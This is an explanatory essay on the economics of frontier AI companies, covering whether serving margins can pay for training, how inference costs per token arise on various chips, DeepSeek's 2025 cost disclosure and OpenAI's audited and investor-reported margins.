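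High margins today are much weaker evidence against the competition argument, which is consistent with them while a company has a better model or chips are scarce. If prices stayed well above the cost of serving for a year while several companies had equally good models and plenty of chips, that would be strong evidence against it. If margins fell each time a rival caught up, and customers left as soon as their contracts allowed, that would support it. Rolfes proposes a quicker test, treating a cut of 15% or more in OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship prices as the start of a real price war. Such a cut would be good evidence of falling margins only if it were larger than any fall in serving costs.

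*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a standard index of market concentration has fallen from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal sellers to five. The number of sellers is less informative about margins, because even two can have a price war if their models are interchangeable, and five can all earn good margins if their models differ. The same study finds that a single company can charge 200 times as much per token for its most expensive model as for its cheapest, a far wider gap than the difference in serving costs. Such a gap would be unlikely if every price were close to cost, and it suggests that competition has so far reduced margins much more on cheap models than on the best ones.

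## The case that serving profits can pay for training

AI companies earn their highest margins on their newest models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that these margins are large enough for each model to earn back its development cost, even while the company as a whole loses money. He made this argument to Stripe co-founder John Collison in August 2025, and in more detail to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026.

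### Three generations of models

In the interview with Collison, Amodei imagined a company that spends $100 million in 2023 to train a model that brings in $200 million in 2024. The company spends $1 billion on a second model in 2024, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and $10 billion on a third in 2025. It loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

Amodei left out the cost of serving to keep the example simple. The table below adds it at a quarter of revenue, the proportion he used with Dwarkesh Patel, and assumes that the third model also brings in twice its training cost. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

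| Model | Trained in | Training cost | Revenue the next year | Serving cost | Profit on the model | Company's result in the training year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| B | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | −850 |
| C | 2025 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | −8,500 |

Let k be the gross profit a model earns over its life divided by its training cost. Every model here has a k of 1.5. A model makes money if k is above 1, but the company makes money in a given year only if k is larger than g, the factor by which training cost has grown since the previous model. With g at 10, model B's gross profit pays for 15% of model C's training, and investors must provide the other 85%. So while training costs are rising this fast, serving profits pay for little of the training directly, though they give investors a reason to pay for the rest.

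Serving costs matter more than the original example suggests. A model that brings in twice its training cost needs a gross margin of 50% to break even, so with a margin of 30% model A would have lost $40 million. In 2026 Amodei gave a more optimistic example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion. Here k is 3, and the model would break even with a margin of only 25%. He said both sets of numbers were only illustrations, and he declined to confirm Collison's suggestion that models pay for themselves in nine to twelve months.

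The argument also requires revenue to keep up with training costs. Amodei thinks spending ten times as much on training might turn a model from a smart undergraduate into a smart PhD student, and says a pharmaceutical company will often value the better model at about ten times as much. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* doubts that customers will keep valuing improvements this highly as training costs rise from $100 million to $10 billion.

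### When training costs level off or a model undersells

Model C earns a gross profit of $15 billion in 2026. If its successor costs $100 billion to train, the company loses $85 billion that year. If the successor costs $10 billion, the same as model C, the company makes $5 billion and can do so every year as long as each new model sells as well as the last. Amodei expects training costs to level off eventually, because the industry's compute is growing about threefold a year, while even an economy with very powerful AI might grow by only 10–20%.

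In this example, the company becomes profitable because its training budget has stopped growing. Without outside finance, it could still multiply that budget by k with each generation, where k is 1.5 in the table and 3 with Amodei's later figures. A takeoff forecast with tenfold budget growth per generation requires either a much higher k or a lot of money from investors.

Suppose model C brings in $5 billion instead of $20 billion, and serving still costs a quarter of revenue. The company loses $6.25 billion on it, more than eleven times what models A and B made together. When each model costs ten times as much as the one before, the loss on one failed model can exceed the combined profit from all the earlier ones.

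Amodei accepts this risk. He told Collison that if models stopped improving, the company would take a one-time loss and return to its previous scale. The loss could last longer if the company had already ordered chips for the next model. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030.

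### How a few companies could keep their margins

Levelling off leads to profits only if margins survive it. Amodei thinks they will, because he expects only three or four companies to compete at the frontier and their models to differ. He compares the outcome to a Cournot equilibrium, in which each company chooses how much to sell and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. No company wants to flood the market, because that would lower the price of everything it sells. If n companies have the same costs and sell identical products, the textbook result is:

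**m = 1 / (n × ε)**

Here m is the gross margin and ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. With three companies, the margin is 33% if ε is 1, and 17% if ε is 2. A margin of 75% would require an ε of about 0.44, meaning that a 1% price cut would raise the quantity bought by only about 0.44%. Having few sellers therefore keeps margins above zero, but much of a margin as high as the one in Amodei's example would probably have to come from differences between the models.

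Amodei says the models differ, even in which kinds of coding they do well, and that cloud computing services differ less but are still profitable. Collison recalls that many people dismissed cloud computing as a commodity until 2015, when Amazon published separate figures showing that its cloud business was very profitable. This is a useful precedent, although moving a company's data and software to another cloud is usually harder than switching to another AI model.

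Cournot's assumptions also fit AI companies better than they fit most software companies. An AI company that undercuts a rival needs more chips to serve the customers it wins, and taking those chips from research delays its next model. A company that values its research therefore has a reason not to sell inference at cost, even if a rival has an equally good model. It loses that reason if it has more chips than its researchers can use well.

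High entry costs should keep the number of sellers small. Amodei says that a newcomer with $100 billion would also need rare expertise, and that its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. The exception he makes is that AI models may learn to build other AI models, which might let anyone compete. He expects this to affect the whole economy, though, and only long after AI has become extremely capable. Dwarkesh Patel thinks the problem could come sooner, because AI research depends heavily on intelligence, which would then be abundant, and because new algorithms already spread unusually quickly. If he is right, margins would be least secure in a fast takeoff, when AI does much of the research.

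### Dividing compute between customers and research

Amodei's account of how companies choose their training budgets starts with the compute they have already ordered. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the company makes $50 billion before other costs. The table, in billions of dollars, adds two cases in which demand differs from the forecast.

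| Demand | Compute for customers | Revenue | Compute for research | Profit before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 30 | 90 | 70 | −10 |
| As expected | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Higher than expected | 70 | 210 | 30 | 110 |

The company makes the most money when it has underestimated demand, but that is also when it has the least compute for research. Higher revenue can therefore mean a smaller training budget until the company uses its profits to order more chips.

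Anthropic's recent results fit this account. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose to $11.6 billion from $4.7 billion in the previous quarter. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra.

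Before other costs, a company in this position makes money if the share of its compute used for research is smaller than its gross margin. Amodei's company has a 67% margin, so it could use up to two thirds of its compute for research. If other costs take 20% of revenue, the limit falls to about 58%.

A high margin also makes it safer to order compute in advance. In the example, revenue could fall a third short of the forecast before the company made a loss. With a 50% margin, it would just break even if revenue matched the forecast. Amodei says Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue were $800 billion. Margins can affect training budgets even when investors would lend the money, because a cautious company with low margins will order fewer chips.

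Amodei expects research to take roughly half of compute because each extra dollar of training improves a model less than the previous dollar did. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion gives the next model only 1.4 times as much compute, and the company might gain more by spending the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers. Dwarkesh Patel objected that if faster AI progress is as valuable as Amodei believes, the company should spend more than half on research and give up the profit. Amodei gives good reasons to expect a share well above zero and well below 100%, but they don't show that it will be close to half.

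A commenter on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* points out that rapid growth makes it harder to split compute between research and serving customers. A company with a steady amount of compute and a 50% margin can serve customers with half of it and use the profit to pay for the other half, which goes to research. But if its compute triples every year, and it wants as much for research this year as it will use for serving next year, it may not have enough. Serving customers with half of next year's compute would mean needing 1.5 times its current total for research alone. The commenter expects such a company to serve some customers through cloud providers, at a lower margin, and keep more of its own chips for research.

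### Testing the claim on GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues did not have figures for individual models, so they tested GPT-5 by counting everything OpenAI sold from 7 August to 11 December 2025, including older models. They estimated revenue of about $6 billion by assuming steady growth from OpenAI's first $1 billion month, in July, to an annualised $20 billion at the end of the year.

The estimate of serving costs starts from a reported gross margin of 33% for the whole year, which implies $8.8 billion in inference costs, and assigns GPT-5's period a share in proportion to its revenue. Adding a small amount for other computing costs brings the total for serving to just over $4 billion. The estimated gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. Because the method divides the year's costs in proportion to revenue, it cannot show whether GPT-5 cost more or less to serve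 than earlier models.

Staff for running the models, marketing and administration cost about another $1.7 billion. After these costs, but before research and payments to Microsoft, OpenAI roughly broke even, with an estimated margin of −5% (interval: −30% to 10%).

The hardest step was deciding how much of OpenAI's research spending, about $15 billion in 2025, to assign to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues counted all the spending between the release of the model o3 in April and GPT-5's launch in August, about $5 billion. Earlier work also contributed to GPT-5, and some of the spending they counted will help later models. GPT-5's gross profit was about $2 billion, so k was only about 0.4. At the 43% margin in OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, k would still have been only about 0.5.

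GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5 in December. By early March 2026, the two models together had made about $4 billion in gross profit, and their development costs were over $7 billion, so k rose to nearly 0.6. Sevilla and colleagues thought three more months of sales might be enough to break even.

Their conclusion depends partly on how long research takes to produce sales. They compared about four months of research with the next four months of gross profit, whereas Amodei's example allows a year. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was about $4.3 billion on their figures, more than the roughly $3.6 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. But if other research costs grew at the same rate, its total research spending in 2024 was about $6.5 billion, more than its 2025 gross profit. Assuming a longer delay will always make a fast-growing company look better, so it matters whether the earlier research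 produced the later sales.

Amodei's claim fits Anthropic much better. According to Epoch AI, the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had a gross profit of $1.8 billion, or 40% of its $4.5 billion in revenue, which covered less than half of its training. In the first half of 2026, its gross profit was about $14 billion, twice what it spent in 2025 on training, salaries and everything else besides serving. Some of the 2026 sales came from models it finished training that year, and the gross profit leaves out the cost of free users, but Anthropic's 2025 spending still appears to have paid for itself easily.

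Much of the difference between the two companies may come from timing, since serving has become far more profitable. Dylan Patel says OpenAI had a negative gross margin when it served GPT-4 on an earlier generation of Nvidia chips. His example of $10 of inference capacity producing $50 in revenue is based on Anthropic's recent sales.

### Whether the next model is optional

A company that stopped training after one successful model might not keep its profit for long, although treating each model as a separate company suggests that it could. Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that a company that stopped training would be profitable for about two months, and would then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. Dubach worries that open models could catch up within six months. If model C lost its customers after six months, its gross profit would be about $7.5 billion, less than the $10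 billion it cost to train.

Amodei agrees that training the next model is part of the business. His argument can still hold, because the company in the table makes $5 billion a year once training costs level off, even after paying $10 billion for a new model every year. But the combined profits on past models are not money that investors could withdraw.

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* also replies that companies have to keep training only because their rivals do. If no company could afford to train a better model, existing models would stay on sale longer and eventually earn back their costs. This is a good reason to think the industry would survive a funding crisis, but it gives much less support to forecasts of fast progress, because the industry would survive by slowing down. The argument also doesn't apply to a company whose rivals could still pay for training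 from another business, as Google can from advertising.

Dwarkesh Patel also argued that an AI company's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so it can make money only if progress continues forever. In the table's terms, a slowdown reduces g, but it may also reduce k by giving rivals time to catch up. If k fell from 1.5 to 0.9, the company would lose $1 billion a year on a constant training budget of $10 billion. Amodei replied that the cloud industry, which has a few large companies and less distinctive products than AI, has stayed profitable. The leading AI companies have kept increasing their training budgets, so there is little direct evidence of what would happen to their margins if they stopped.

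## What it costs to serve a model

In Amodei's examples, serving costs a quarter of revenue, while Zitron argues that it costs more than all of it. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how much chip time a token takes, what the company pays for that time, and the price it can charge. Chip time per token varies widely, even for a single model. In benchmarks from 2026, a token cost about thirty times as much to serve in a chat as in a long coding session, with the same model generating tokens at the same speed.

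### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so each requires another pass through the weights.

The weights sit in memory next to the processor, which has to fetch them for every pass. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the fact that a chip can read weights and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

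**time per pass = the longer of (size of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (arithmetic per token × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)**

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads from its memory. Batch size is the number of requests it handles together.

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion weights that take up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.14 milliseconds. (The model needs at least two H100s, since each holds 80 gigabytes, but the total chip time is the same.) If the chips decode for a single user, their arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

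Batching lowers the cost per token because one reading of the weights can serve every request in the batch. At Erdil's price of $2 an hour for an H100, decoding for one user costs about $24 per million tokens. With 100 users the cost falls to 24 cents, and with 300 to about 8 cents. At 300 users the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so a larger batch would make everyone wait longer without lowering the cost further.

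Real services cost more than 8 cents to run. Erdil's full model, which includes network delays and realistic chip speeds, gives about 70 cents per million tokens for a typical setup that uses 17% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Prefill uses more of that capacity because it runs thousands of prompt tokens through the weights together, even for one user. Erdil expects it to use at least 50%, so an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o had roughly this ratio.

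### How stored context limits the batch

During prefill, the model computes numbers for each token in the prompt, which it uses again whenever it writes a new token. Storing these numbers in memory, in the KV cache, avoids recomputing them. Batching lets users share each read of the weights, but each user has a separate cache that must be read separately.

For example, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 244 of them. The rest could hold the caches of about 1,100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, but only 11 conversations of 100,000 tokens. Only those 11 conversations would then share the cost of reading the weights, and reading their caches would take longer than reading the weights. Erdil calculates that at this length, reading the cache alone costs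 about $6 per million output tokens.

Developers have therefore redesigned their models to store less. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 60 kilobytes per token, but does more arithmetic as a result. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, replaces most of the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) point out that the saving is smaller in practice, because a provider has to save copies of the summary during a conversation to be able to resume it later.

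Chips with more memory also help. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than its B200, but in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* the B300 setup held about twice as much context, 43 million tokens against 22 million. The weights take up the same space on both, so all the extra memory can go to the cache. But the B300 costs more to own, and its cost per token was about the same as the B200's.

### Why faster output costs more

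A provider can speed up each user's output by using smaller batches and spreading the model over more chips. Fewer users then share each reading of the weights, and the chips spend a larger part of each pass sending results to each other. Erdil finds that for every model, adding chips beyond some number makes it slower.

In one setup that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so each token took about thirty times as much chip time. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a server with eight B200s could write about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model. The fastest software SemiAnalysis tested reached 494, with weights stored at twice the size. At such speeds, the chips spend much of their time starting and coordinating thousands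 of small programs.

A higher cost per token need not lower the margin, because customers also pay more for speed. Erdil compared the model's cost curves with the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, and inferred that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so customers would pay about eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. This is a guess about customers based on what providers chose to sell, but AI companies have since introduced fast modes at premium prices, and SemiAnalysis thinks these may earn higher gross margins than ordinary service.

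### From chip-hours to dollars per token

Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* calculates the cost of a token by dividing a chip's hourly price by the number of tokens it can produce in an hour. That assumes the chip is always fully loaded. Adding utilisation, the tokens a chip actually serves as a share of what it could serve at full load, gives:

**cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost ÷ (tokens per hour × utilisation) × 1,000,000**

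In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, each chip handled 1,599 tokens per second while giving every user 50 tokens per second, which comes to 5.76 million tokens an hour. Renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour in early December 2026, up from $6.38 three months before, according to figures from the index firm Ornn in CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). At 80% utilisation, a million tokens cost:

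**$8.92 ÷ (5.76 million × 0.8) × 1,000,000 = $1.94**

At 30% utilisation the cost is $5.17. The table also includes two other hourly prices for a B200. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running one costs a very large cloud company $1.73 an hour. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s at short notice.

| Hourly cost of a B200 | 100% utilisation | 80% | 50% | 30% |
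|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.73 (owned) | $0.30 | $0.38 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| $8.92 (rented, December 2026) | $1.55 | $1.94 | $3.10 | $5.17 |
| $14.00 (short notice, spring 2026) | $2.43 | $3.04 | $4.86 | $8.11 |

Cutting utilisation from 80% to 30% multiplies the cost by 2.7, and paying the December rent instead of the owner's cost multiplies it by five. An AI company with a long contract probably pays something between the owner's cost and that rent.

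These figures count input and output tokens together, at eight input tokens per output token, so they are not directly comparable with a list price for output. Whole requests are easier to compare. At the December rent, a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 1.7 cents at 80% utilisation and 4.6 cents at 30%. Low utilisation reduces the margin much more for a company that pays a lot for its chips. If the customer pays 5 cents, this drop in utilisation cuts the compute margin from 65% to 7% at the December rent, but only from 93% to 82% at the owner's cost.

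### Peak demand and short-notice chips

It is hard to keep utilisation high because a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Suppose traffic averages 60% of its peak, and the company keeps 20% more capacity than the peak requires in case of a surge. Customers then use half of the capacity it pays for, so each token costs twice as much as at full load.

The chips usually keep running in quiet hours, but with smaller batches. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. The cost per token rises most steeply when there are fewer than about five simultaneous requests, so it is expensive for a small company to run a large model for only a few customers.

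A big AI company can fill quiet hours with work that can wait, such as discounted overnight jobs or its own research. If researchers use the chips at night, the cost of those hours belongs in the training budget, so the serving margin looks better even though total spending hasn't changed. How well a company can fill quiet hours depends on its hardware. SemiAnalysis notes that a provider can reassign general-purpose chips between jobs by changing software settings, whereas a company that buys specialised chips for fast output fixes its capacity for that job when it places the order.

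A company that orders too little capacity may have to rent more at short notice, and the chips may not be available. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that on-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026 until at least April. Contract prices for the H100, by then more than three years old, rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026.

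Short-notice prices can also fall quickly. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Anthropic gave back some of its rented chips, and SpaceX cut the hourly rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. CFi.CN found spot prices largely stable a few days later, so it is too early to say the shortage is over. If it is, cost per token will fall first for companies that rent month to month.

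### DeepSeek's figures for one day in 2025

AI companies rarely publish what they spend to generate tokens, but DeepSeek released figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. Its service ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day.

DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned if every user had paid the price of R1, its reasoning model. The table uses the prices in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

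| Tokens | Billions | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |

The total comes to about $562,000, and DeepSeek's own unrounded figure was $562,027. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives the result as a "cost profit margin" of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. As a share of revenue, the theoretical profit comes to:

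**($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $562,027 = 84.5%**

Strictly, this is a compute margin, but the gross margin would be only a little lower.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue that day was "substantially lower" than the theoretical $562,027, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. It charged much less for V3, its other main model, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. With half of the theoretical revenue, the margin would have been 69%, and with a quarter, 38%. DeepSeek needed about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the cost of the chips.

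The cost estimate is also favorable because it includes only the servers in use. The service needed 278 servers at its peak, and paying for that many all day would have raised the cost to $106,752 and lowered the theoretical margin to 81%. Users also got only 20 to 22 tokens per second, a slow speed that allows large batches. The disclosure is good evidence that a large, efficient service could produce tokens for far less than R1's list price in early 2025, but it provides little evidence of what DeepSeek earned. The models and chips it covers are also now out of date.

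### What makes tokens cheaper

Most leading open-weight models now use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but it reduces memory reads by less because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32, a single token requires reading about 3% of the experts' weights, but by Erdil's formula a batch of 32 tokens requires reading 64% and a batch of 128 requires 98%. To get the full benefit, a provider needs a batch roughly 32 times as large as for an ordinary model. The design therefore favours companies with a lot of traffic, and a small host of the same open model will probably have higher costs.

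Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the chip has less to read. Erdil estimates that going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost of serving Llama 3 70B from 70 cents to 23 cents per million tokens and makes it faster. Quantisation also frees memory for the cache. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used serving program, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed two chips with 4-bit weights instead of four with 8-bit weights, and that requests took up about a quarter of the cache, where before they had often filled it. But a provider can make this saving only once. The DeepSeek V4 Pro benchmarks already use 4 bits, and using far fewer would make the weights too coarse to be useful.

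Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens and the large model to check all of them in one pass. If the small model guesses four tokens at a time and the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, each reading of the large model's weights produces about three tokens instead of one. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises its cost by only 12%.

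Better serving software continues to cut costs on chips that companies already have. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, the cost of serving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on B300s fell by 56% in less than two months in the autumn of 2026, though one GLM result on AMD's chips got 7% worse. The benchmark holds the hourly price of a chip constant, but market rents change. If a company's rent had risen by 40%, as the B200's did in three months, the same software improvement would still have cut its cost per token by 38%.

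New chips bring larger but less predictable savings. Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, reports that Nvidia says its GB300 system, which links 72 chips in one cabinet, can cut the cost of a token by up to 35 times compared with the H100's generation. That is a best case, for work that needs quick replies. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the GB300 with the B200 on coding sessions. At 72 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost 0.8 cents on the GB300 and 5.9 cents on the B200, but at 109 tokens per second the B200 was 16% cheaper. The gap at the lower speed may be exaggerated, because for some setups SemiAnalysis counts only the chips that do prefill or only those that do decode. For chat at 200 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro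 between $1.41 and $5.92 per million tokens, depending on which of Nvidia's newer systems ran it.

### Long agent tasks and long answers

An AI agent works in many steps, such as reading a file, changing it and running a test. At each step, the software around the model sends it the whole history again. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. Without caching, the model would process about 2.5 million input tokens in total. If the provider keeps the KV cache between steps, the model processes only the 100,000 new tokens.

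SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from recorded coding-agent sessions, in which the median request has 140,000 tokens of input. In principle, 99.2% of those tokens could come from the cache, leaving about 1,100 to process. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of such sessions at 0.9 cents per million tokens, at the owner's price and 50 tokens per second for each user. The chat benchmark on the B200 gave 30 cents at the same speed. The newer B300 explains little of the difference, because the two chips cost about the same per token on agent sessions.

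Each token is cheap, but an agent uses many of them. Fifty requests of 140,000 tokens each total seven million tokens, which would cost about 6 cents at the agent rate and $2.10 at the chat rate. The provider's profit on an agent therefore depends heavily on keeping the agent's history in the cache, even while the agent waits several minutes for a test to finish. On the B200, SemiAnalysis found 73% of the input in the chips' own memory and another nearly 20% in the server's slower memory. The older H200 has less memory and relied so much on the server's slower memory that delays became unreasonable as the number of users grew.

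Caching does much less for models that reason at length before answering, because they have to decode every token of the reasoning. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, measures the cost of a correct answer instead:

**cost per correct answer = cost per output token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy**

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* measures a model's cost per correct answer. At $1 per million tokens, a model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer and is right 80% of the time costs 1.25 cents per correct answer. At $3 per million tokens, a model that writes only 1,000 tokens per answer and is right 75% of the time costs 0.4 cents. The measure leaves out the harm done by wrong answers, so it suits work that is easy to check.

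Long reasoning affects margins differently depending on how customers pay. When they pay by the token, an answer that is twice as long brings in twice the revenue at about twice the cost, so the margin hardly changes. On a flat subscription, the extra cost reduces gross profit. A developer that trains its model to reason more briefly will therefore improve its margin on subscribers, but will earn less from customers who pay by the token unless they ask for more answers.

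## What OpenAI's accounts show

A company's accounts are a better guide than a benchmark to how much revenue is left after the cost of serving its models. A benchmark gives the cost of a token on a busy chip, while accounts also include the cost of idle chips, free users and customer support. OpenAI has not published full accounts, but Zitron obtained its audited statements for 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. The statements show a gross margin of 28% for 2024 and 43% for 2025. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

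The figures for 2026 come from documents that OpenAI gave its investors. The table is in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Research and development | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.70 | 2.65 | 1.05 | 28% | 7.81 | 8.78 |
| 2025 | 13.07 | 7.50 | 5.57 | 43% | 19.18 | 20.92 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 39% | 8.6 | 9.3 |
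| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | 12.3 |
| Q3 2026 | 10.0 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | about 13.5 |

OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, more than two and a half times its revenue. Gross profit covered 13% of research and development costs in 2024, 29% in 2025, and about 25% in the first quarter of 2026.

The third-quarter loss in the table, $13.5 billion, is an estimate that adds stock-based pay to the adjusted operating loss, which excludes it. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports third-quarter stock-based pay of $2.6 billion. The same calculation matches the reported first-quarter loss of $9.3 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per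 dollar earned* puts that quarter's adjusted loss at 122% of revenue, or about $7 billion, and stock-based pay was $2.3 billion.

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.35 billion before it assigned part of the loss to other owners, far larger than its operating loss. As with Anthropic, most of the net loss ($41.55 billion) was a paper loss from changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, in the year OpenAI became a for-profit company.

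Between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI's costs other than stock-based pay rose by about $4 billion, while revenue rose by $1 billion. Between the second and third quarters, those costs rose by about $4 billion again, but revenue rose by $3.3 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss shrank as a share of revenue because revenue growth sped up while costs kept rising at about the same pace.

It is unclear how the gross margin changed in those two quarters. Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion in inference costs for 2026, and OpenAI's first-quarter cost of revenue was already 25% of that. The projection could hold only if serving costs stayed at about $3.5 billion a quarter, which would have raised the margin to 65% by the third quarter. That seems too high, especially since OpenAI cut some prices in July.

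### Whether the margin is rising

Reports on the first quarter of 2026 correctly describe OpenAI's 39% margin as both a rise and a fall, because they compare it with different periods. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* describes a rise from 33% in the first quarter of 2025, while 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, describes a fall from about 42% for the whole of 2025 (42.6% before rounding).

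Revenue tripled over the year, so it must have been about $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025. If the margin was 33% in that quarter, it averaged about 44% over the rest of 2025 and then fell below that average in the first quarter of 2026.

The 33% figure for the first quarter of 2025 is a little doubtful. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* cites reported revenue of $4.3 billion and cost of revenue of $2.5 billion for the first half of the year, a margin of 42%. If the first-quarter figure is right, the second-quarter margin must have been about 49%. An increase that large is possible, but the reports may use slightly different definitions. There is good evidence that OpenAI's margin improved between 2024 and 2025, but little evidence that it was still improving in early 2026.

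### Where the cost of free users goes

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying subscribers, according to Obsolete. OpenAI's published line items don't show where it records the cost of serving users who don't pay. One reader commenting on Obsolete thinks this cost goes into cost of revenue by default, and another suspects that OpenAI counts free tokens for companies as marketing.

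Sales and marketing expenses grew suspiciously fast, from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. But Cape Fear Advisors point out that only 9% of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft, compared with 81% of cost of revenue. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing, so its share of sales and marketing should have been much larger if those expenses included much of the cost of serving free users. If Microsoft also received 81% of the spending on free users, the $527 million it received from sales and marketing implies that at most about $650 million of those expenses went to serving them.

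This limit isn't firm, because OpenAI may have served more of its free users on other companies' chips. PitchBook (2026) estimates that serving free users cost about $2.9 billion, or roughly $3 a year for each of 910 million people, and assumes that a separately reported gross margin of 33% already includes this cost. A 33% margin on 2025 revenue implies serving costs of about $8.8 billion, $1.3 billion more than the audited cost of revenue.

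The accounts therefore don't allow an exact margin with free users included, but they do allow a range:

| Free-user serving missing from cost of revenue | 2025 gross margin with it included |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| $0.65 billion (the limit based on Microsoft's payments) | 38% |
| $1.3 billion (the gap between the two reported margins) | 33% |
| $2.9 billion (all of PitchBook's estimate) | 20% |

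The bottom row is hard to reconcile with PitchBook's view that 33% already includes free users. A margin between 33% and 43% is more likely. Obsolete argues from the audited figures that OpenAI earns more from ChatGPT than it spends on serving all its users, including free ones. This holds even at a 20% margin.

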